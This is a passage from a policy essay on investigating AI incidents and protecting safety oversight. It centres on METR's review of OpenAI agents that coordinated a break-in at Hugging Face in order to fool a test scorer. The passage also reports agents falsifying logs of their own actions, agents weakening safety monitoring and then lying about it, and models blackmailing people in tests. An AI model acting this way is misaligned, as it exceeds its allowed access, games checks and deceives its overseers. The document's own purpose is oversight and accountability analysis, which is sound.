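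The agreement listed seven questions. METR was to establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test's design had contributed. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the agents' earlier message boards, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

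The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents' activity. OpenAI said its own researchers had also lost access to it.

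METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's AI services for free. OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

The investigators also admitted they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

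### What METR found

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack, dividing the work among themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents recruited others, which were running out of time, to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing the test.

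The agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had quickly found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that they joined in anyway because they thought it would help the group's wider effort to cheat. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. A search found no agents that had tried to warn a human, though a few had briefly considered it.

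OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a different emphasis. It calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes the agents' worries about the scorer. The difference affects the fix. Hiding the answers better could help if agents mainly wanted the answers, but it would do little about agents that already had them and wanted to cover up how they got them. OpenAI's plans partly address the second problem, since it is now training models to recognise a broken task and stop.

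The internal review also found things that METR could not. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. METR's agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and an outsider could hardly have studied it without those records.

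### What an internal review might have missed

METR's clearest contribution was to find out how much evidence was missing. OpenAI first chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and identified 15 about the attack, but could trace only three to the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a set that covered a bit over 90%.

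The fuller set changed the findings. The investigators could now trace the larger cheating projects that the attack had grown out of. They also found that agents had falsified records of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples were small and obvious tests, but later reviewers may have to treat an agent's log as possibly falsified.

OpenAI might have found all this without help, since its own inquiry was still going on. Its report used METR's findings, so we can't tell what it would have found alone. But METR had to ask whether the sample was complete, because it could not vouch for evidence that someone else had selected. An internal team that already knew its agents had broken in would have had less reason to ask.

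Hugging Face's own account provided another check. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had published the 23-page account in July, while OpenAI was still promising a full one. OpenAI could not easily have left out what Hugging Face had already described. A victim without good records would have had to rely on OpenAI's version.

METR's work had serious weaknesses too. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were longer than a million tokens. Even at a million tokens each, they would take a person reading 250 words a minute more than 30 working years, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. Its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. Having another developer's model read the transcripts as well would be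 a sensible precaution.

The largest gap is that METR could not examine the decisions to let the test run on 27 June and to approve the restart on 7 July. OpenAI's technical report leaves the handling of warnings to a separate review by the company. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Kahn wants a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. A US Senate subcommittee planned its own investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the subcommittee's letter asked OpenAI how it had responded to the attack.

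Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was also making up its rules for outside investigations as it went along. Two of the three had worked on this investigation before the company dismissed them.

No one outside OpenAI has confirmed that the repairs would work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it used lessons from this incident to improve the monitor it used in its investigation. If those lessons also shaped the monitor now in use, OpenAI tested it on a case the company had already studied, and the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a new incident.

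### OpenAI's published cases and the Medicare breach

OpenAI later began to publish smaller cases in which its agents had misbehaved. *Fortune* reported that it had published 19 by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Four days later, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

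Like pilots' reports, these cases are useful because other developers can check whether their own agents do the same. OpenAI admits that it cannot explain one of them, which makes the series more believable. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and when, so the 19 cases cannot show how often its agents misbehave. A company that looks harder will also find more cases, so a longer list does not prove a worse record.

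In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

An organisation that doesn't know about a breach cannot close the security gap, warn the people whose data it holds or save records that it would otherwise routinely delete. It also has to accept someone else's judgement that the harm was small. A company should therefore notify the victim as soon as it has good reason to suspect a breach, and correct the details later. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the connection.

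### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines for signatories.

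| Where | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

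Under the EU code, developers also send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Lawyers could argue about whether that meets the definition, so a company's duty to report may depend on what a model was trying to do, which takes weeks to investigate. The EU's law also has a gap because it exempts some research and testing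 on models not yet on the market.

The deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident or realises that its model was involved. If the Hugging Face break-in qualified and the deadlines ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it under the EU code and until 4 August in California. It told the public on 21 July. The more damaging delay came earlier, when staff had evidence of escaping agents but had not recognised what it meant. A reporting deadline does not shorten that delay, and might give a company a small reason not to investigate too closely.

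These rules also don't require a developer to tell the victim, although privacy and security laws sometimes do, and they leave the investigation to the developer. California at least separates two roles that the FAA once combined, by having its emergency office receive the reports and its attorney general seek the penalties. The European Commission, by contrast, receives reports under the EU code through its AI Office and can also fine the companies that send them.

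### When someone outside should lead

A company should have an outside investigator lead the review if the incident was severe, if it harmed people or organisations outside the company badly enough that the company ought to notify them, or if a senior manager's decision may be among the causes. An incident is severe if it killed or seriously injured someone, could easily have done so, or involved a model escaping the company's control. For other incidents, the team can run its own blameless review and have someone from another department read it.

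The Hugging Face break-in meets the first two conditions, and probably the third because of the restart on 7 July. The Medicare breach meets the second, even if the direct effects were minor. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 meets the third because the company went ahead despite its expert testers' doubts. When Anthropic's classifier blocked people who asked about their lab results, a team review would normally have been enough. But the company had knowingly accepted a broad filter to launch sooner, so a complaint about that decision should have gone to someone who had not made it.

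The managers whose decisions are in question should not judge whether the conditions apply. The head of risk assessment could decide within a few days, or a board committee could decide instead if the head of risk assessment had approved the release. Whoever decides should choose the outside lead if in doubt, because the company can narrow an inquiry later more credibly than it can widen one that people already distrust.

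Outside investigations take time and attention. NTSB investigations usually take one to two years, and at one major model release every 110 days, a developer might release three to six new models before the final report. An AI investigator would need to publish early findings within about a month, as the NTSB does, and urgent warnings sooner. The staff time is more manageable. METR's three investigators spent a total of 18 person-days at OpenAI. Even if each of the 19 published cases had received the same effort on site, that would have taken one person about a year and a half, and most of those cases would not need that much.

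The outside lead investigator should set the questions and the dates, get the complete records by default, and interview managers as well as engineers. The developer's engineers should help establish the facts but not draw the conclusions. The developer can ask to remove details that would help an attacker, but someone other than the people being criticized should decide on each request, and the report should mark every removal. The lead investigator should return a few months later to test the fixes.

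No public body yet has the NTSB's role for AI, so for now a developer has to appoint its own investigator. The board's safety committee should make the appointment, and should agree the terms before anything goes wrong. OpenAI and METR agreed their terms nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, when the company already had some idea of what an investigator might find.

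## Protecting the people whose job is to object

An outside investigator depends on employees who are willing to explain what happened. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. About five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, other safety staff will have noticed how abruptly such a job can end. A company can make these jobs more secure, but every protection has drawbacks and a loophole.

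### Borrowing from independent agencies

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) suggested copying the protections of bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and interest from government securities funds the bank instead of money from Congress. These protections let it raise interest rates before an election without anyone's approval.

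Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, wanted something similar for OpenAI's Preparedness Team and its Safety Advisory Group. The board would ratify appointments, members would be protected against removal, and a fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. He did not think a strong board was enough by itself. The OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman in 2023 was soon replaced. A board also learns about a model from the company's staff, so a chief executive who controls the staff controls much of what the board knows.

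Caputo's description of OpenAI is partly out of date. He wrote that membership of the advisory group rotated every year, which left little room for institutional memory. The April 2025 framework lets leadership reappoint members, so the group can keep its experience, but anyone who wants to stay has to satisfy leadership every year. The Preparedness Team no longer has its old form and may no longer exist. Caputo also expected OpenAI to give up its unusual structure. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors. His main complaint still holds because the framework does not protect the advisers from removal, though the rewrite announced in August 2026 could change this.

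The comparison with agencies is imperfect because Congress writes an agency's protections into law, whereas a company can usually rewrite its own policy. Even legal protections may fail. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, another of Caputo's examples, without citing any of the causes for removal that the law requires. That September the Supreme Court let one of the dismissals stand while it considered the case.

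Caputo accepts that protected safety teams would slow decisions and use money that could go towards useful products. He also thinks governments would still have to regulate AI developers.

### Six protections and their loopholes

If only the board can appoint or remove the head of risk assessment, an executive cannot dismiss that person over an unwelcome finding. But directors then have to judge a specialist they seldom see at work, and they may protect someone who is bad at the job. An executive who can't remove the head can still reorganise the department, move its best people or give the most important models to another team, so the board needs to approve those changes too. It also needs to hear appeals from more junior staff, since the head of safety may be the person dismissing them. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him he was no longer trusted.

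Fixed terms help only if they are long enough. At the usual pace, an adviser with a one-year term sees about three major releases before leadership decides whether to reappoint them. A single non-renewable term of four or five years would remove the need to please anyone, but the company would be stuck with a poor choice for just as long. Executives can get round a fixed term by leaving the post vacant, filling it with an "acting" head they can replace at any time, or hinting at a good job afterwards.

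A separate budget stops managers from underfunding a team they cannot dismiss. If risk assessment costs $50 million a year, a fund earning 4% would need $1.25 billion to pay for it indefinitely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, so this fund would take about 1% of it. Chips are harder to protect than money, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. A guaranteed share of the chips will sometimes sit idle while product teams wait for more, and managers will want to borrow it.

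AI developers usually pay their staff partly in shares, which gives safety testers a financial stake in the launches they assess. A tester who owns $2 million of shares loses $100,000 on paper if a delayed launch lowers the company's value by 5%. The company could pay testers entirely in cash, but they might then earn far less than the colleagues they are judging, and good candidates would go elsewhere. A possible compromise is to pay them in shares they cannot sell for five years. This gives testers a reason to worry about a disaster that would hurt the company, but not about harm that falls only on other people. Either arrangement can still fail if promotions and discretionary bonuses reward testers for approving launches.

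Guaranteed access to data prevents managers from choosing what an assessor sees, though executives can still hide something by discussing it in calls that leave no record. Access also gives more people the chance to leak secrets, by accident or on purpose. Broad access puts the assessors themselves at risk too, because it gives them more rules to break. Each kind of access should come with written terms and an end date.

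The right to speak to outside experts lets employees check a worry with someone who does not depend on the company. It again risks leaks, and companies often respond with confidentiality agreements that are much broader than they need to protect their secrets. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Vague rules can silence people just as effectively, because cautious employees who are unsure what is allowed will say much less than they could.

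### The dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the three dismissals on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later, the three published their letter, addressed to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

Korbak says OpenAI told him its reason aloud but not in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which largely means keeping their written reasoning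 a reliable guide to what they are doing. Korbak and colleagues write that he had discussed this work with directors and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

All three deny being the source of a September article in *The Information* about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

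OpenAI disputes their version. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its rules on handling information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a public statement, it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not published its specific reasons for the firings.

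Outsiders cannot settle this from the public evidence. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private, so OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence against it, and the three have an obvious interest in how people see them. An investigation into one leak could easily turn up several unrelated breaches, but so could a search for an excuse to dismiss someone.

The letter's signatories want OpenAI to keep Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and they fear that the dismissals may become a pretext for dropping METR. They also ask the company not to go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could grant this last request without conceding anything about the dismissals, and doing so would probably make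 its own rules easier to enforce.

With protection against removal, someone other than the employee's managers would have decided whether the rule was clear and whether the employee had broken it. An employee who had broken a clear rule would still have lost the job. A company that suspects a leak has to be able to cut off access immediately, but it can do that by suspending the person on full pay while a board committee hears both sides. The company would spend a few weeks' salary and some of the directors' time. If OpenAI's evidence is good, a hearing would also have made its account much easier to believe.

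### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

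Much of what worries a tester, such as a rushed test or a model that flatters people, falls short of that. But the Act also requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports that the company ignored its own framework may be covered. A detailed release policy is therefore more useful to staff than a vague one.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

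The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press, for example when the public is in imminent danger. A researcher in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it. American federal law mostly protects reports about particular subjects, such as securities fraud. An employee of a listed AI developer could therefore be protected for reporting that the company had misled investors about safety.

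None of these laws clearly protects an ordinary technical conversation with an outside evaluator. METR, for example, is neither a public authority nor an employee's manager. Whether the law protected any of the three OpenAI employees depends on facts that neither side has made public. Even where the law does apply, it mainly offers compensation after a long case, and the model will have been in use for years by then. A company that wants its staff to speak freely to an evaluator has to grant that right in a contract that lists the organisations and subjects covered.

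### What Anthropic's trust can and cannot protect

Most of these protections ultimately depend on the board, so it matters who chooses the directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of them. The trust's rules were still secret on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz carried a *Wall Street Journal* article about how little investors knew (*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and included the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

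The trust owns one special share that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a second special share for a company owned by the seven co-founders. This second share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share follows the public's votes, and it disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

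Anthropic's seven founders have votes far out of proportion to what they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, and Lichtenberg puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the seven own roughly 10%. If they give away 80% of that, as each has pledged, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the votes. They would then have less to lose personally from a delayed launch. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the seven, so he has far more security than a safety officer usually has, but he also owns part of the company he is supposed to restrain.

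This structure can protect directors who delay a profitable model, because angry investors cannot vote them out. If the directors ignored a serious warning, the trust could replace its own appointees, and a new majority could replace the chief executive. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can't reinstate a tester or approve a budget, and it may never hear that a tester was overruled.

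The trust's majority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the rules at the time the chief executive could break a tie.

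Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, which makes it easier for them to disagree with management. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so executives can't replace a critic, although fellow trustees could. However, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be agreeable, and a waiting period of a year or two would remove most of that incentive. American law already makes an audit firm give up a client for a year if one of its auditors leaves to run that client's finances.

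Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of voting share for certain limited matters, and Rijo reports that they lose it if they join a competitor. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics, so they will need safety staff to tell them when something is wrong.

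The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust appears to have elected both. They would be a sensible pair to hear appeals from safety staff, and better suited to it than the nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

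### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Some people think no protection inside these companies will be enough. On 8 October 2026, the day the OpenAI letter appeared, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work at these companies is not slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a talented safety researcher may speed up the race by solving problems that would otherwise delay a launch.

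For years he played down the risks of his own research because he loved the work, and he suspects others are doing the same. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, on colleagues who were resigned to the race and just tried to do their own part safely.

Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. The record of the past two years supports him. It took internal testers to find the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and only people with access to the training data could have worked out why Claude models blackmailed people in tests. METR's best work has also relied on employees who could explain what it was looking at.

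When someone who raises objections resigns, their replacement may report fewer problems. The independent assessor in the earlier worked example stops 72% of problems. A replacement who sees as many but reports only half of them would stop 40%. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and that the organisation then loses its most effective critics. Resigning can draw attention to a problem, but each person can do it only once. Staff who stay can act together, as 394 OpenAI employees did when they signed a petition on pacing AI development.

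Bengio has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and is asking people to join organisations like it. He could still be right, and LawZero has no shareholders to satisfy. Joe Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. His knowledge of how Anthropic works will be useful at METR, though less so each year.

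The case for leaving is strongest for people whose work mainly helps the next model ship, and for those who have raised serious concerns and seen nothing change. It is weaker for an assessor whose findings still reach the people who decide. An assessor who stays could write down in advance what would make them leave, such as a release that broke the company's own policy, since it is easy to get used to small compromises.

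### What isolation costs, and whether rotation helps

People's knowledge also fades when they stay at the company but move to a protected post, and colleagues may confide less in someone who can take a complaint straight to the board. Job security does nothing to resolve this conflict Woods described between independence and involvement.

One remedy is to move people between embedded and independent posts. The figures here are invented to allow a rough comparison. Suppose an assessor fresh from the training team sees 90% of problems in the first year and 10 percentage points fewer in each later year. An independent assessor reports 90% of what they see, and an embedded one with a deadline at stake reports 50%, as before. Rotating assessors who expect to return to their old manager report 60%.

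| Arrangement | Average share of problems seen | Share of those reported | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post in the training team | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Independent post for five years | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Independent post for two years, then back to the old manager | 85% | 60% | 51% |
| Independent post for two years, then a job the old manager does not control | 85% | 90% | 77% |

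Rotation does better than the five-year post only if people who expect to move on are still willing to report at least about three-quarters of what they see (0.63 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.74). Their willingness depends mostly on who controls their next job.

Research on internal auditors suggests that this danger is real. Many companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. Christ, Masli and colleagues found in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (2015) that these companies had worse financial reporting than others, although closer oversight reduced the difference. The companies chose their own arrangements, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

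Rotation has other drawbacks. Internal auditors normally wait a year before judging work they were responsible for. If an AI developer followed this rule, a new assessor on a two-year term could not judge the model they know best until the term was half over. They could spend that year explaining the model to another assessor, who would make the judgement. Short terms also bring back the loss of institutional memory that Caputo noticed, so a company should stagger them and keep a few permanent assessors.

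The company can send a returning assessor to a job where they cannot influence the training, such as building misuse safeguards for a different product, instead of retiring every held-out test they have seen. It should settle that job before the assessor's term begins, with the board's agreement, so that no manager can later offer a better one to an assessor who has been easy to work with.

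## Auditing the arrangement and recognising its failure

A company can write all of these protections into its rules and still not follow them. An assessor may have a guaranteed right to see incident records but wait three weeks for each one. A board committee may be ready to hear appeals that no employee has dared to bring. Someone who neither designed the arrangement nor works under it should check periodically whether it works as described.

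### What internal auditors examine

In banks and most listed companies, this job belongs to internal audit, the third line of the three lines model, which usually reports through the board's audit committee. (People also use the term loosely for any check that a company runs on itself.)

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, compares the head of internal audit with the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large a risk is. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that estimate.

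Auditors look for faults in the company, including the safety team that looks for faults in the model. If testers report that a model failed 300 times at a dangerous task, auditors would ask whether the testers had a version without refusal training, who decided that 300 attempts were enough, whether anyone reworded the conclusion, and whether the executive who approved the release had read it beforehand. They would not normally repeat the test.

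Schuett's main complaint was that nobody at a frontier developer seemed to be responsible for finding out whether its safety practices worked. A company may never test for some dangerous ability, or the people who built a model may play down a worrying result. Auditors could review how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and check whether it follows its own safety framework. Because pausing a launch is so expensive, staff may complete the framework's steps without taking them seriously. Auditors are more likely to notice this if they attend meetings and interview people as well as read documents.

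Auditors would also give the board information that has not passed through the chief executive, and give worried employees someone to talk to. Schuett admits that receiving whistleblowers' reports is not a typical audit job. But California's law might cover such reports, because it protects those made to a colleague with the power to investigate.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies linking it to stronger controls and less fraud, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. American banks that had to appoint risk officers became no safer, so AI developers should not expect much from an audit team that exists mainly to satisfy a rule.

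Schuett also acknowledges drawbacks. Auditors who found flaws in the six months of safety work OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4 might have delayed the release by weeks or months. Senior managers can win auditors over informally, whatever the reporting lines. Few people know both auditing and AI, and internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. A publicly listed developer could therefore have a capable audit team that never examines its safety tests.

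### Four choices in setting up internal audit

Schuett left open how a developer should organise the work, and Gomez and colleagues addressed that question in December 2025. They found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outsiders mostly tested particular models and safeguards. The table summarises the choices they examined.

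| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model, the systems around it, or the company's governance | Audits of the model examine the danger directly but cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay useful longer but can miss technical failures. |
| Who does it | Employees, an outside firm, or employees who bring in outside specialists | Employees know the company and already work inside its security. Outsiders look more independent but know less and have to take sensitive material outside. |
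| How often | Once a year, several times a year, after a particular event, or continuously by software | Frequent audits stay current but take up the time of engineers and safety staff. |
| What auditors can see | Policies and organisation charts, detailed procedures, interviews and incident records, or the model and its logs | More sensitive material gives better evidence but does more damage if it leaks. |

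The Equifax breach of 2017 shows the danger of auditing governance alone. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had policies for handling incidents and lists of its risks, but attackers exploited known software flaws that it had failed to patch. An auditor who read only the policies might have found little wrong. Auditing an AI model also leaves a gap, because it cannot show whether the people who approved the release considered the results. Since outside evaluators already test the models, a new audit team would probably add most by examining the systems and decisions around them.

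Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit who is an employee and can call in outside specialists. An employee knows where to look and can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. A developer that needs to start quickly could use an outside firm first, as the British online bank Monzo did in 2018 before bringing most of the work in-house by 2024. The company's own safety researchers are the obvious recruits for an in-house team, but they would have to wait before auditing anything they had helped to build.

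High-risk parts of a company normally get an audit once a year. An AI developer that makes a major release every 110 days would release about three models between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, nearly half the time between releases. It makes sense to audit slow-changing things, such as the board's role, once a year and to review the handling of a launch or incident soon after it happens. Software can check simple rules continuously, for example by alerting the auditors when a release goes ahead without a required signature, but someone also has to audit the software.

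Auditors can learn what a company intends to do from its policies, and what its staff do under pressure from interviews and incident records. To judge a test or a filter, they also need technical material, which is the most dangerous to share. When Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined the written reasoning of two OpenAI models, OpenAI reduced that danger by limiting how much Apollo could see and for how long. If auditors cannot see enough, Gomez and colleagues want them to offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

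### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) promised to set up much of this structure when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments, which at first had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House published on 3 December after its AI task force met the companies.

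| Commitment in September | Dates set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems | Form a team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
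| An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

On paper, this closely follows the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. Its most useful feature may be that the people who run the controls, the internal auditors and the outside auditor all report to independent directors, who can compare what each group tells them.

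The December wording is weaker than the accord's in one respect. Under the accord, the internal team checks whether the company's monitoring works. In Stan's summary of the December commitments, the team's task is "to monitor model safety". A company could meet that deadline by pointing to the people who already run its monitoring, which would leave nobody inside the company checking their work.

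The dates also leave little time for an audit before the board meets. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December has a month until its board committee is due to review compliance, and it may not have minimum standards for the auditor to apply until the month ends. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mascellino's account mentions no rule on who chooses the auditors, who pays them, what they may see or whether they can publish their findings. If the companies decide all of this, they will have much the same power over their auditors as the factories in Gujarat had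 before the experiment there.

Some of these gaps may close. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accept that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that task force head Jay Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body. Such a body could give every auditor the same terms, which would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. But the companies under audit would probably have a large say in it, and they might agree on undemanding terms.

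### The assurance duty in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires less outside checking but is backed by a regulator. According to Gomez and colleagues, commitment 8 requires a signatory to decide and document who is responsible for assessing whether its management of severe risks works, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can assign the assessment to its own staff or an outside firm and organise it as it likes.

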